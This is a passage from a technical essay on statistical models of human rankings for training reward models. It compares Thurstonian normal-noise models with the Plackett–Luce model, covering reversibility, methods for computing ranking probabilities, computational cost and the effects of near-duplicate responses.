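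More than half of the shortfall from the Plackett–Luce figure of 0.523 comes from a difference in scale, and scaling up the rewards removes that part. After this adjustment, no order's probability differs between the two models by more than 0.027. The rare orders still differ considerably in relative terms. "B, C, A" is about 1.7 times as likely with normal noise as under Plackett–Luce, and "C, A, B" is about a third less likely. Fitting the Plackett–Luce model to rankings with normal noise also distorts the estimated rewards, and the amount of distortion depends on how many of the ranks the analyst uses.

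The probabilities in the normal column violate Luce's Ranking Postulate. Among annotators who put A first, B beats C 70% of the time, compared with 73% when annotators see only those two. Among those who put C first, A beats B 65% of the time. An annotator who puts C first has probably had an unusual reaction to at least one response, and A's noise is more likely than usual to be low. In the Plackett–Luce model, the corresponding figure is 75.2% whichever response comes first.

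Marden makes a related distinction between two ways of ranking. In a Thurstonian ranking, the annotator has one reaction to each response and sorts the reactions, which Marden calls a "one-shot deal". In a staged ranking, the annotator picks a favourite, then reacts afresh to the remaining responses, and so on. With normal noise, the two models give different probabilities. Fresh reactions at each stage would raise the probability of "A, B, C" from 0.483 to 0.501 and that of "B, A, C" to 0.220, and lower that of "A, C, B" to 0.185. With Gumbel noise, the two models give the same probabilities, which Marden is inclined to regard as a fluke rather than a sign of a deep connection.

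### Ranking from the worst response up

Because the normal curve is symmetric, "A, C, B" and "B, A, C" are equally likely in both normal columns, and so are "B, C, A" and "C, A, B". The Plackett–Luce probabilities differ within each pair.

Multiplying all the utilities by −1 reverses every ranking. It also changes the signs of the rewards, but leaves the distribution of the normal noise unchanged. A list that runs from worst to best therefore follows a Thurstonian model with the same covariance matrix and the signs of the rewards reversed. Yellott calls a model with this property reversible. The general condition in the 1980 paper covers correlated noise, and every Thurstonian model satisfies it, whatever its covariance matrix.

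In the running example, B lies halfway between A and C, so changing the signs of the rewards is equivalent, apart from a constant, to exchanging A and C. Reversing "A, C, B" gives "B, C, A", and exchanging A and C then gives "B, A, C", so "A, C, B" and "B, A, C" must have the same probability. This holds for any symmetric noise. Yan and Yoo also worked through the example with uniform noise, which spreads evenly over an interval, and again found matching probabilities: 20/96 for the first pair of orders and 5/96 for the second.

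Gumbel noise has a long right tail, so a response is more likely to do surprisingly well than surprisingly badly. The ranking "C, A, B" requires the lowest-rated response, C, to rise two places, while "B, C, A" requires the highest-rated, A, to fall two. The Plackett–Luce model gives the first ranking a probability of 0.057 and the second 0.022. The model also gives B the same chance of beating A as C has of beating B, so "B, A, C" must be more probable than "A, C, B" by the same difference, 0.035.

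Yellott showed that for independent, identically distributed noise of any familiar kind, a model for three or more items is reversible only if the noise is symmetric. Some unusual asymmetric distributions give reversible models for a limited number of items (such as three but not four), but only symmetric noise does so for every number of items.

The conflict between Luce's axiom and reversal was known before this explanation. In 1960, Henry Block and Jacob Marschak built on a result of Luce's to prove that three plausible assumptions cannot all hold unless every order is equally likely. The first is that people's choices and rankings come from a common set of utilities. The second is that people build a ranking by independent choices, whether they start with the best item or the worst. The third is that a best-to-worst list and a worst-to-best list have the same probability when they describe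 the same order.

The proof needs only three items. The first two assumptions imply Luce's formula in both directions, and agreement on pairs then requires the weights for picking the worst to be the reciprocals of the weights for picking the best. Equating the two formulas for "A, B, C" gives

w_B² = w_A × w_C,

so B's reward must lie halfway between the other two. That happens to be true in the example, and both directions do give 0.523. But the same condition must hold for "A, C, B" and "B, A, C" as well. Each response must then lie halfway between the other two, which is possible only if all three rewards are equal.

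Marden points out that one can derive this contradiction without mentioning utilities, so it is not an objection to Thurstone's approach. It suggests that Luce's axiom is a stronger assumption than it appears. Anyone who accepts the axiom for picking the best response needs a reason to reject it for picking the worst.

If an annotator has already formed an opinion of every response, discarding the worst first only records those opinions and does not reveal the shape of the noise. InstructGPT's annotators, who rated each response before ranking, were probably close to this case. A better guide to the noise is whether large deviations in perceived quality tend to be upward or downward. For example, if a response contains a subtle factual error that only some annotators notice, those who do will rank it much lower, and little else is likely to push a response equally far up. Such noise has a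 long left tail, whereas the Plackett–Luce model assumes a long right tail, so the symmetric Thurstonian model would be a compromise.

An annotator may instead look at the remaining responses afresh before each elimination. If the choice of the worst obeys Luce's axiom, the right model is Plackett–Luce applied to the reversed list, with each response's chance of elimination proportional to exp(−r). In the example, this swaps the probabilities within each of the two mismatched pairs, so that "A, C, B" gets 0.207 and "B, A, C" gets 0.172. The analyst can fit this model with the same software by reversing every list and changing the signs of the estimated rewards. Its fit to the data will usually differ from that of the ordinary version, so comparing the two is an easy way to check whether annotators ranked from best to worst or from worst to best. A Thurstonian model fits equally well in both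 directions, so it can't be used for this check.

Real annotators may do some of each. Marden suggests that a person might first pick out the worst item, then divide the others into groups and compare pairs within each group. If half the annotators followed the ordinary Plackett–Luce model and half the reversed one, "A, C, B" and "B, A, C" would each have a probability of 0.189, and "B, C, A" and "C, A, B" would each have a probability of 0.040. All six probabilities would then be within 0.02 of those in the stretched normal column. Symmetric noise is therefore the more natural choice when annotators' habits are unknown, although it improves accuracy only slightly with three responses. The finished ranking does not show the sequence in which annotators placed the responses, so a team that wants to know more could record it.

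## How hard the Thurstonian integral is to compute

Statisticians have long regarded the Thurstonian integral as a serious obstacle. Evans, Rivest and Stark (2014), in *Leading the field*, call Thurstone's normal model "rather daunting computationally". Ding, Imbens and colleagues (2024), in *Computationally Efficient Estimation of Large Probit Models*, write that analysts have mostly applied the usual methods to fewer than ten alternatives. Annotators who rank four to nine responses stay within that range, so the integral may be less of an obstacle for their rankings. The amount of computation depends mainly on the covariance matrix. If the noise is independent, the integral takes very little computation for any number of responses, and one shared source of correlation adds a modest amount. An unrestricted matrix usually requires simulation or approximation.

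### Closed forms for three and four responses

A ranking of three responses has two successive utility differences. Let h and k be their means divided by their standard deviations, and let ρ be their correlation. The probability of the order is then Φ₂(h, k; ρ), the bivariate normal distribution function, which most statistical software includes. It equals

Φ(h)Φ(k) + (1/2π) ∫ exp[−(h² + k² − 2hk sin θ) / (2 cos² θ)] dθ,

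with θ running from 0 to arcsin ρ. The product Φ(h)Φ(k) would be the whole answer if the two differences were independent, and the integral corrects for their correlation. In the running example h and k are both 0.612 and ρ is −1/2. The product is 0.533 and the correction −0.050, which gives the 0.483 in the earlier table. Evaluating the integrand at only three points is enough to get all three decimals right.

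If the rewards are equal, h and k are zero, the integrand is 1 everywhere, and the formula shrinks to

P = 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π).

With ρ = −1/2 this is 1/6, as it should be. The formula also covers unequal variances, which change ρ. Evans and colleagues give an equivalent expression for how often each of three items comes first. Suppose responses A, B and C have equal rewards, but A's noise has four times the variance of B's or C's. Annotators then put A first 39.8% of the time and B and C first 30.1% of the time each, although each pairwise comparison splits evenly. They also put A last 39.8% of the time.

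For four responses with equal rewards, the probability of a ranking is 1/8 plus the sum of three arcsines divided by 4π. For five, the formula in SAS's *Compute the orthant probability for the 4-D multivariate normal distribution* needs a complicated sum of one-variable integrals as well as arcsines. Simple formulas therefore cover only short rankings of equally good responses, so they are not much use for estimating rewards. However, an integral can be practical to compute without a closed form. Φ has none, and the pairwise probit model is still considered tractable. The difficulty depends on how many function evaluations an accurate answer takes.

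### Independent noise

With independent noise, the integral over all K utilities breaks into K integrals over one utility each. We number the responses from best to worst in the annotator's order, and let fₖ be the density of Uₖ, a normal curve centred on rₖ. We define Gₖ(x) as the probability that responses k to K are in the annotator's order and Uₖ is below x.

For the last response there is no order to satisfy, so G_K(x) is just Φ((x − r_K)/σ). For any other response, suppose Uₖ takes the value u. The remaining responses must then be in order, and the best of them must have a utility below u. The probability of that is Gₖ₊₁(u), because under independence the value of Uₖ affects the lower responses only by setting this ceiling. Weighting by the density of u and adding up gives

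Gₖ(x) = ∫ fₖ(u) Gₖ₊₁(u) du, with u running from −∞ to x.

The probability of the whole ranking is G₁(∞).

A computer stores each G as a list of values on a grid of M points. It computes the next list by multiplying each value by the density and keeping a running total. The calculation takes about K × M steps, or 1,152 for nine responses and 128 grid points, whereas a grid over all nine utilities at once would have about 9 × 10¹⁸ points. Hayter, in *Recursive Integration Methodologies with Statistical Applications*, credits the recursion for ordered variables to a 1996 paper with Liu and shows that the error falls quickly as the grid gets finer. Halving the spacing divides the error by about 4 with the trapezoidal rule, and by about 16 with Simpson's rule and cubic interpolation.

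Mi, Miwa and Hothorn (2009), in *New Numerical Algorithm for Multivariate Normal Probabilities in Package mvtnorm*, tested a recursion of this kind on problems with known answers. One is equivalent to ranking six equally good responses, where every order has probability 1/720. With 128 grid points, the program matched this to every digit shown. For the equivalent of eleven responses, the exact probability is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. The program came within two or three parts in a million of this value in less than a hundredth of a second, while the package's standard Monte Carlo routine was off by 5% to 7%.

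Running the recursion with Gumbel noise shows why the Plackett–Luce model needs no grid. The starting function is exp(−w_K e⁻ˣ), and one pass turns it into

[w_(K−1) / (w_(K−1) + w_K)] × exp(−(w_(K−1) + w_K) e⁻ˣ).

This is the same kind of function with the two weights added together, multiplied by one factor of the Plackett–Luce formula. Each further pass adds another weight to the sum and multiplies by another factor. Normal curves do not keep their form from one pass to the next, so the software has to store the function as a list of numbers.

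The recursion also handles incomplete rankings easily. If an annotator orders only the top three of nine responses, the recursion starts from the product of the six unranked responses' distribution functions and then makes three passes. Hayter treats this as a special case of a recursion over a tree.

Rankings are tractable under independent normal noise, despite claims to the contrary, because the recursion computes their likelihood. Researchers do not always use it. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) models how communities rank potential recipients of aid, using a version of Thurstone's model due to Mosteller and Daniels. It describes maximum likelihood estimation as non-trivial because of the form of the likelihood, and uses Bayesian inference instead. There may be other good reasons for that choice, but if the noise is independent, as this version of the model normally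 assumes, the recursion would compute the likelihood directly.

### One shared factor

If the utilities are correlated through a single factor, the computation needs one more integral. In the model Uᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢf + eᵢ, the utilities are independent given f, with means rᵢ + λᵢf. The recursion therefore gives the probability of the ranking for each value of f, and the overall probability is the average of these over the normal distribution of f. Hayter describes a medical application with the same structure, in which the outer integral runs over an estimated variance.

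In the earlier example, where A and B are long and C is short, three values of f are enough to approximate the integral closely. The exact probability of the order "A, B, C" is 0.460. The probability is 0.483 for annotators with f = 0, 0.698 for those with an unusually strong taste for length (f = 1.73), and 0.136 for those with an equally strong distaste for it (f = −1.73). Averaging these three probabilities with weights of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, a standard quadrature rule, gives 0.461.

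With Q values of f, the computation takes Q × K × M steps, or 23,040 for nine responses, 128 grid points and 20 values of f. A second factor would multiply this by 20, so the method works better for one or two sources of correlation than for five. If an annotator ranks many sets of responses and f is a taste that stays the same across them, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of all that annotator's rankings inside one outer integral. Mixed logit models put the same kind of outer integral around the Plackett–Luce formula.

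### The GHK simulator for an unrestricted matrix

When every covariance is free, the utilities are harder to separate, but the probability can still be computed exactly. Miwa, Hayter and Kuriki (2003), in *The evaluation of general non‐centred orthant probabilities*, showed how to write any orthant probability as differences between probabilities that the recursion can handle. The number of these probabilities can reach (K−2)!, or 5,040 for nine responses. On a 2.8 GHz Pentium processor, Mi and colleagues timed the method at 0.02 seconds for a problem the size of a six-response ranking, 10 seconds for nine responses and 90 seconds for ten. Craig, in *A new reconstruction of multivariate normal orthant probabilities*, rebuilds the probability from autoregressive sequences instead, which is more efficient in many cases.

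Most analysts simulate. The usual method is the GHK simulator, named after John Geweke, Vassilis Hajivassiliou and Michael Keane. Ridgway (2014), in *Computation of Gaussian orthant probabilities in high dimension*, sets it out as importance sampling, which means drawing from a convenient distribution and correcting with weights. For four responses there are three successive differences, with means μ₁, μ₂ and μ₃ and covariance matrix S. The Cholesky decomposition writes S as LLᵀ, where L has zeros above its diagonal. The differences then become

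D₁ = μ₁ + L₁₁η₁
D₂ = μ₂ + L₂₁η₁ + L₂₂η₂
D₃ = μ₃ + L₃₁η₁ + L₃₂η₂ + L₃₃η₃,

where the η's are independent standard normal variables. All three differences must be positive, and the triangular form lets the simulator impose these conditions one at a time:

1. Compute the probability that D₁ is positive, q₁ = Φ(μ₁/L₁₁). Draw η₁ from the part of the normal curve where D₁ is positive.
2. With this η₁, compute the probability that D₂ is positive, q₂ = Φ((μ₂ + L₂₁η₁)/L₂₂). Draw η₂ from the part of the curve where D₂ is positive.
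3. With both values, compute q₃ = Φ((μ₃ + L₃₁η₁ + L₃₂η₂)/L₃₃). No further draw is necessary.
4. Multiply q₁, q₂ and q₃, repeat with new draws, and average the products.

We can extend the running example with a fourth response whose reward is −1.111, so that each response is about 1.11 above the next. We keep the noise independent so that the estimate can be checked against the exact probability of the expected order, which is 0.309. The first condition always has probability 0.730. If both draws fall at the middle of their permitted ranges, the other two conditions have probabilities 0.694 and 0.682, and the product of all three is 0.345. If both draws fall at the 90th percentile, those two probabilities drop to 0.447 and 0.326, and the product drops to 0.107. The products have a standard deviation of roughly 0.12, so the average of 100 has a standard error of about 0.012, or 4% of the exact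 probability. Counting how often four simulated utilities come out in the expected order would take about 15 times as many draws for the same precision.

The average is an unbiased estimate of the probability, and its standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws. If the random numbers are held fixed, the average changes smoothly with the rewards and covariances, unlike a simple count. Software can therefore use ordinary gradient methods to maximise the simulated likelihood.

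The integral is routine to compute for small fixed sets of items. Stata's manual chapter *Intro 6* fits a Thurstonian model with correlated noise to 415 people's rankings of four job characteristics, using 642 evenly spread points instead of random draws to compute each probability. The fit converged after 24 iterations. Ties require more computation because the program adds up the likelihoods of all the ways of breaking them, and a four-way tie can be broken in 24 ways. In the full data, 87% of respondents had ties, and including them made the fit about seven times slower per person.

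Ridgway's results suggest that the GHK estimate is less reliable for long rankings. For one family of covariance matrices, he proves that its relative variance grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The distribution of the estimate also becomes skewed. The average depends heavily on a few very large products that most runs miss, so most runs give estimates that are too low, even though the method is unbiased. With 1,000 draws, this effect was visible for rankings of ten items. A particle filter, which discards the draws with the smallest weights and duplicates those with the largest as it runs, did better.

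The ten-item test used independent noise, however, so the recursion could have given the exact answer without simulation. The test is still useful as a warning for correlated noise, where an exact check takes a lot of computation. At ten items, using more draws is probably enough to fix the problem, since each draw takes so little computation.

### Filling in the utilities

Another approach, Gibbs sampling, treats the utilities as missing data and never computes the probability of a ranking. If the utilities were known, estimating the rewards and covariances would be an ordinary regression problem. For the order "A, B, C", the sampler draws a new utility for B from its normal distribution given the other two utilities, restricted to the interval between them. It then draws a utility for A above B's and one for C below B's. After doing this for every ranking, it draws new rewards and a new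 covariance matrix given all the utilities, then repeats the process. Yao and Böckenholt applied this method to Thurstonian ranking models in 1999.

Each draw takes very little computation, but successive draws are correlated, so the chain needs a long run before its averages stabilize. Ding and colleagues note that Gibbs sampling is sequential and can become slow in high dimensions.

The same idea gives the gradient that a reward network needs. For normal noise, the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the rewards is

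Σ⁻¹ (E[U | order] − r).

The gradient for each response is the change in its expected utility after seeing the annotator's order, divided by the noise variance. In the running example, the order "A, B, C" raises the expected utility of A from 2.22 to 2.75, leaves B at 1.11 and lowers C from 0 to −0.53. The gradients are therefore 0.323, 0 and −0.323, compared with 0.305, 0.019 and −0.323 under Plackett–Luce. The two models differ more when the order is unexpected. For "C, B, A", the gradients for A, B and C are −1.127, 0 and 1.127 under the Thurstonian model, and −1.448, 0.523 and 0.925 under Plackett–Luce. A developer could estimate the expected utilities by averaging samples, use them to compute the gradients and backpropagate these through the network.

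Monte Carlo EM uses such averages in two alternating steps. The expectation step samples utilities consistent with each ranking and records their means and covariances. The maximisation step finds the rewards and covariance matrix that best fit these averages. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia applied the method to rankings in 2012. When rewards are linear in measured features, the maximisation step finds their coefficients by weighted regression, which has an explicit solution. There is no explicit solution for a neural network, so it would train for a while to predict the average utilities before the next round of sampling.

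### Approximations without sampling

The integral can also be approximated without random draws. The transport researcher Chandra Bhat published a family of analytic approximations in 2018, and Nair, Bhat and colleagues use the simplest of them in *On the use of probit based models for ranking data analysis*. Like the GHK simulator, it imposes the conditions one at a time, but after each one it treats the remaining differences as normal with an updated mean and variance instead of drawing a value. In the four-response example, the three probabilities are 0.730, 0.660 and 0.634. Their product is 0.305, about 1% below the correct 0.309, and computing it takes only three evaluations of Φ. The result is smooth and free of sampling noise, but more computing time does not reduce its error.

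Nair and colleagues used the approximation to fit thousands of models in a simulation study with eight items and data sets of 500 rankings each. They conclude that estimating a Thurstonian model in the usual applications "should no longer be intractable". A study on that scale is decent evidence for the claim, at least for linear rewards.

Ding and colleagues apply a related idea to the EM algorithm. They replace the sampling in the expectation step with expectation propagation, which uses an ordinary normal distribution to approximate the distribution of the utilities given the person's choice. In simulations with 2,000 observations and small choice sets, the method was about as accurate as simulated likelihood and considerably faster. It also ran with more than 100 alternatives, although 2,000 observations seemed too few for good estimates beyond 50. All these tests used choices of a single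 item, not rankings. Rankings should not be harder for the algorithm, because expectation propagation converges faster when each condition restricts a single variable, and each condition in a ranking restricts only one of the successive utility differences.

Huch and Keane (2026), in *Amortized Inference for Correlated Discrete Choice Models via Equivariant Neural Networks*, do the heavy computation in advance by training a small network on simulated choices. They train it to predict the choice probabilities for any utilities and covariance matrix and to match the gradients. Computing each probability then takes one pass through the network. They report substantial gains over GHK in accuracy and speed.

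Their network also predicts single choices, but the probability of a ranking can be rewritten as the probability of a choice. The choice is between a reference option with utility zero and, for each successive difference Dₖ, a rival with utility −Dₖ. A person picks the reference option exactly when all the differences are positive, so the probability of ranking K responses in a given order equals the probability of one choice among K options. A network trained on choices could therefore evaluate rankings, provided its training data included the negatively correlated differences that rankings produce. Its accuracy on rankings would need to be checked, which the recursion makes easy when the noise is independent.

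### The cost beside a reward model

In reward modelling, the relevant comparison is with the computation needed to score the responses. A common rule of thumb is that a language model's forward pass takes two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). InstructGPT's reward model has 6 billion parameters, so it needs about 6 trillion operations per response if the prompt and response together have 500 tokens. The table compares this with the number of one-variable function evaluations in each method, assuming 128 grid points, 20 values of the shared factor and 1,000 GHK draws.

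| Responses | Recursion, independent noise | Recursion, one factor | GHK, any matrix | Exact method, any matrix | Operations in reward model's forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 512 | 10,240 | 5,000 | 768 | 24 trillion |
| 5 | 640 | 12,800 | 7,000 | 3,072 | 30 trillion |
| 6 | 768 | 15,360 | 9,000 | 15,360 | 36 trillion |
| 7 | 896 | 17,920 | 11,000 | 92,160 | 42 trillion |
| 8 | 1,024 | 20,480 | 13,000 | 645,120 | 48 trillion |
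| 9 | 1,152 | 23,040 | 15,000 | 5,160,960 | 54 trillion |

Even at a generous 100 operations per evaluation, the one-factor recursion and GHK use less than a ten-millionth of the arithmetic in the forward pass for nine responses. The exact method for an arbitrary matrix uses about a hundred-thousandth. Training also needs gradients, but they multiply the arithmetic for both the integral and the model by a small factor, so these ratios change little.

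The amount of arithmetic can be a poor guide to running time. A graphics processor that sustains 100 trillion operations per second would score nine responses in about half a second. The exact method took 10 seconds on a problem of this size, which would make it by far the slowest part of training, and 33,000 such rankings would keep one processor core busy for almost four days. The standard Monte Carlo routine took 0.14 seconds in the same tests, which is still noticeable if a program handles one ranking at a time on an old processor while the graphics chip sits idle. Both the recursion and GHK consist of simple operations that a graphics chip can do for many rankings at once, so a developer can avoid the delay by writing the calculation for that hardware. The Plackett–Luce model needs no such effort, which is a better argument for it than the amount of arithmetic.

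### What remains difficult

An unbiased estimate of a probability does not give an unbiased estimate of its logarithm. The logarithm falls more when an estimate is too low than it rises when the estimate is too high by the same amount, so the simulated log-likelihood is too low on average, by about half the relative variance of the probability estimate. In the four-response example, the shortfall is roughly 0.007 per ranking with 10 draws and 0.0007 with 100. Because the shortfall varies with the rewards and covariances, the fit drifts towards values that the simulator estimates precisely. Ding and colleagues cite the standard result that the number of draws must grow with the square root of the sample size for the estimates to be as good as exact maximum likelihood.

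Gradients have the same problem, because the gradient of a log-likelihood divides one simulated quantity by another. The random error does little harm in neural network training, which already relies on noisy gradients from small batches and averages out the noise over many steps, but the systematic error remains. For rankings of up to nine responses, the obvious fix is to use thousands of draws, which take very little compute compared with the forward pass.

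Any method needs care with very small probabilities. If nine responses are equally good, each order has a probability of about 2.8 in a million. An error tolerance of 0.0001, the loosest setting in the tests by Mi and colleagues, is too large to be useful here because it is 36 times that probability. Fitting depends on the logarithm of the probability, so the relative error matters. Ridgway recommends calculating in logarithms, and switches to a different way of drawing from the normal curve when the permitted region lies far out in its tail. For large problems, Ridgway also imposes the least probable conditions first, which reduced the number of wild estimates in 50 or more dimensions. Such steps matter most for surprising rankings, which also have the largest gradients.

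For a fixed covariance matrix, the Thurstonian log-likelihood is concave in the rewards, as in the Plackett–Luce model. Ding and colleagues point out that it is not concave in the covariance matrix, so an algorithm may stop at a local maximum. The matrix must also remain positive definite, meaning that every weighted combination of the noise terms must have a positive variance. Keeping every correlation between −1 and 1 does not guarantee this. For example, three noise terms cannot all have correlations of −0.9 with one another, because their sum would have a negative variance.

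Ding and colleagues solve this for a fixed set of items by constraining the sum of the diagonal entries of Σ⁻¹. Updating the matrix then only requires solving an equation in one unknown, and the updated matrix is always positive definite. In a reward model, where the matrix changes with every prompt, the factor model keeps it valid if the network outputs a loading λ for each response alongside its reward. The matrix is then built from the covariances λᵢλⱼ plus independent noise, which works for any set of responses the annotator sees.

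## Near-duplicate responses and the independence assumption

Correlated noise matters most when a set contains two responses that are nearly the same. The economist Gérard Debreu raised the problem of near-duplicate options in 1960, a year after Luce published the choice axiom. His options were a Debussy quartet, Beethoven's eighth symphony, and the same symphony under a different conductor. Economists now usually use vehicles as the example. *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) uses a yellow bus, a red bus and a train. A traveller who is indifferent between bus and train, and does not care about colour, should still take the train about half the time when there are two buses, but Luce's formula reduces this to a third.

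The same thing can happen when a language model answers one prompt several times. Suppose an annotator ranks three responses with equal rewards: A, B and A′, which is A with one adjective replaced by a synonym. If the annotator ranked only A and B, B would come first half the time. The Plackett–Luce model gives all three responses the same weight, so adding A′ lowers B's chance of coming first to 1/3, although A′ offers the annotator nothing new.

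### What correlation does to the ranking

In a Thurstonian model, the noise terms of A and A′ can have a correlation ρ, while B's noise is independent of both. A correlation of 0.8 means that reactions common to the two copies, such as a taste for their style, account for 80% of each copy's noise variance. Let every noise term have variance 1. B comes first if U_B − U_A and U_B − U_A′ are both positive. Each difference has variance 2. Their covariance is 1 + ρ, where the 1 comes from B's noise, which appears in both, and the ρ from the copies. Their correlation is therefore (1 + ρ)/2, and the arcsine formula for equal rewards gives

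P(B first) = 1/4 + arcsin((1 + ρ)/2)/(2π).

The probability that B ranks between the copies A and A′ follows from an identity in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025). B beats A′ either by coming first or by coming second behind A, so P(A, B, A′) = P(B beats A′) − P(B first). Here B beats A′ half the time, so this equals 1/2 − P(B first). The mirror-image order A′, B, A has the same probability, so the total is 1 − 2 × P(B first).

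| Correlation between the copies | B first | B between the copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.385 | 0.230 |
| 0.8 | 0.428 | 0.144 |
| 0.95 | 0.464 | 0.071 |
| 0.99 | 0.484 | 0.032 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 |

B comes last as often as it comes first. At a correlation of 1, the copies always have the same utility, and the model gives Debreu's answer. The model approaches that answer slowly as the correlation rises, because for a correlation ρ near 1, B ranks between the copies with probability roughly √(1 − ρ)/π. Even at ρ = 0.99, this happens in about 3% of rankings.

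Correlation also changes what the first pick implies about the second. At ρ = 0.8, A′ beats B in 75% of the rankings with A in first place, because an annotator who puts A first probably likes what the copies have in common. In the Plackett–Luce model, the figure stays at 50%.

Replacing Gumbel noise with normal noise does not solve the problem by itself. If three responses have equal rewards and independent, identically distributed noise, each has a 1/3 probability of ranking first by symmetry, whatever the shape of the noise. With unequal rewards, normal noise can even do slightly worse. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 75% of the time. After an exact copy of A is added, B should still rank first 25% of the time, but the Plackett–Luce model predicts 14.3% and the independent-noise Thurstonian model predicts 12.0%. The latter already violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA),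 so to handle duplicates correctly, a model must represent what the copies share as well as give up IIA.

### Counting the same evidence twice

When an annotator ranks both copies of A above B, a model with independent noise counts this as two largely separate defeats for B. The size of the effect depends on the model. Under Plackett–Luce with equal current rewards, the gradient for B's reward is −1/2 when an annotator prefers A to B in a pair. If B comes last of three, the gradient is −5/6, because B had a 1/3 chance of being chosen at the first stage and a 1/2 chance at the second. The copy therefore multiplies the effect of one opinion by 1.67. If B comes first of three, the gradient is +2/3, which is 1.33 times as large as for a pair.

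With independent normal noise, the factor is 1.5 in both directions. It falls to 1.17 when the copies have a correlation of 0.8, and to exactly 1 when they are perfectly correlated. Splitting the ranking into pairs gives the full factor of 2, since B loses once to A and once to A′. Letting annotators mark the copies as tied doesn't help, because the Plackett–Luce model then adds the probabilities of the two orders of A and A′, and the gradient for B remains −5/6.

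A prompt that produces several near-identical responses therefore has more influence on the reward model than the annotator's opinions justify. Such responses are likely for short factual questions, where a language model has few ways to vary the answer.

The same assumption can exaggerate the theoretical benefits of long rankings. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) proved in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that an algorithm that learns from rankings of K items can need about 1/K as many queries as one that learns from pairs, when K is small. The proof uses a property of the Plackett–Luce model: comparisons between non-overlapping pairs are independent. Under the model, a single ranking of four copies of A and four copies of B would therefore give four independent comparisons of A with B. Wang and colleagues warn that the gain "might be an artifact" of the model, because one person seems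 unlikely to judge the copies independently.

Their warning applies to every random utility model with independent noise, not only Plackett–Luce. In these models, two comparisons that share no response also share no noise term, so they are independent. The independent-noise Thurstonian model would therefore imply the same gain. If A and B are equally good, and the noise terms for copies of the same response have a correlation of 0.8, two non-overlapping comparisons agree 80% of the time instead of 50%. Four such comparisons are then worth only about 1.4 independent ones for estimating how often A beats B. Ranking eight different responses may still be much more informative than comparing two, but the proof's factor of K does not measure how much more.

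### When copies change which response wins

Double counting can shift the rewards as well as make a model too confident, and the direction of the shift depends on what annotators report. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) studies a population in which 60% of people like one kind of message, 40% like another, and each person is indifferent between messages of the same kind. If people choose their favourite from two messages of the popular kind and one of the other, the popular messages get 30% of the choices each and the unpopular one gets 40%. A softmax fitted to these choices gives the unpopular message the higher reward because the two popular messages split the vote.

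Whole rankings from the same people contain more information. The unpopular message comes first in 40% of them, last in 60% and never in the middle. In a pair, 60% of people prefer the popular kind. Fitting both independent-noise models to each type of data gives the following predictions of that share.

| What annotators report | Plackett–Luce | Independent-noise Thurstonian |
|---|---|---|
| Preference between two messages | 60% | 60% |
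| Favourite of three | 43% | 44% |
| Whole ranking of three | 67% | 61% |

Whole rankings include last places, which show that most people like the unpopular message least, so neither model reverses the preference. The Plackett–Luce model overestimates the preference because a last place has a larger gradient than a first place. The model with symmetric noise weights the two equally, which removes most of the bias in this example. However, it still predicts far too many rankings in which the unpopular message falls between the copies. A Thurstonian model with perfectly correlated copies would give 60% in every row.

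Xu and colleagues also produced the reversal with real text. For the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", they sampled concise answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. They also used GPT-4 to simulate an annotator who wanted a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. A reward model trained on 800 pairs picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. Another, trained on 800 sets of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, picked it in less than 50% and tended to give the GPT-3.5 answers higher rewards.

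This is what the softmax formula predicts. If three equally good answers together attract 70% of the choices, each has a weight of only 0.78 relative to the fourth. The experiment used a single prompt and simulated annotators, so it shows how the failure happens but not how often. It also recorded only each annotator's favourite answer. If the annotators had returned whole rankings and kept the three GPT-4 answers together, a Plackett–Luce fit would have estimated the preference for GPT-4 at about 80%, which is too high but still favours the right model. Ranking data like InstructGPT's are therefore much less prone to this particular failure than data in which annotators click on the best of several responses.

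In the theoretical version, the reversal occurs when the popular kind of message has a larger average share of the sets containing both kinds than the share of people who like it. The fitted rewards then favour the less popular kind. In mixed pairs, the popular kind's share is always one half, so the rewards favour it whenever a majority likes it. But if a language model writes the popular kind 80% of the time, that kind makes up an average of 66% of mixed sets of four, and the rewards favour the other kind even if 60% of people like the popular one. A model that already gives most people what they like is thus more likely to learn to favour the less popular kind from best-of-four data.

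Some training methods have a related problem even when people compare only two responses at a time. In inclusive learning, developers train a language model so that the ratio of its probabilities for two texts matches the ratio of people who prefer each. Suppose there are 10 ways to phrase an idea that 60% of people prefer and 100 ways to phrase its rival. Each phrasing of the popular idea gets 1.5 times the probability of each phrasing of the rival, but the rival has ten times as many phrasings, so the model expresses the popular idea only 13% of the time.

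### Copies in a pool of pairwise comparisons

Near-duplicate responses can also affect ordinary reward models trained on pairs. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, give an example in which three types of annotator with different tastes compare a fixed pool of responses two at a time. Overall, 64% of annotators prefer response a to b, 64% prefer b to c, and 55% prefer c to a. The standard method fits a single Bradley–Terry model with a small penalty on large rewards, which ranks the responses by their average win rates. Response a leads b by 53% to 50%. Adding an exact copy of c puts b ahead of a, by 53% to 51%, because b does well against c, and c now counts twice in the average.

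This happens because one set of rewards cannot reproduce a cycle of majority preferences. The fitted rewards are therefore a compromise, and copying a response changes the weight each comparison gets in the fit. If a single Bradley–Terry model described the annotators correctly, the copy would make almost no difference. The cause is different from the one in Debreu's example, because no annotator here ranks both copies together with a third response.

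A Thurstonian model would not help with this example, because it cannot produce a cycle either. With normal noise, a majority prefers a to b only if a has the higher reward, whatever the covariance matrix. Procaccia and colleagues instead reweight the data, giving each response a weight equal to the share of all possible responses that lie closer to it than to any other response in the pool. Two near-copies then split roughly the weight that one would have had alone. They prove that with these weights, and enough comparisons of every pair, adding a copy changes the rewards by an arbitrarily small amount if the copy is close enough.

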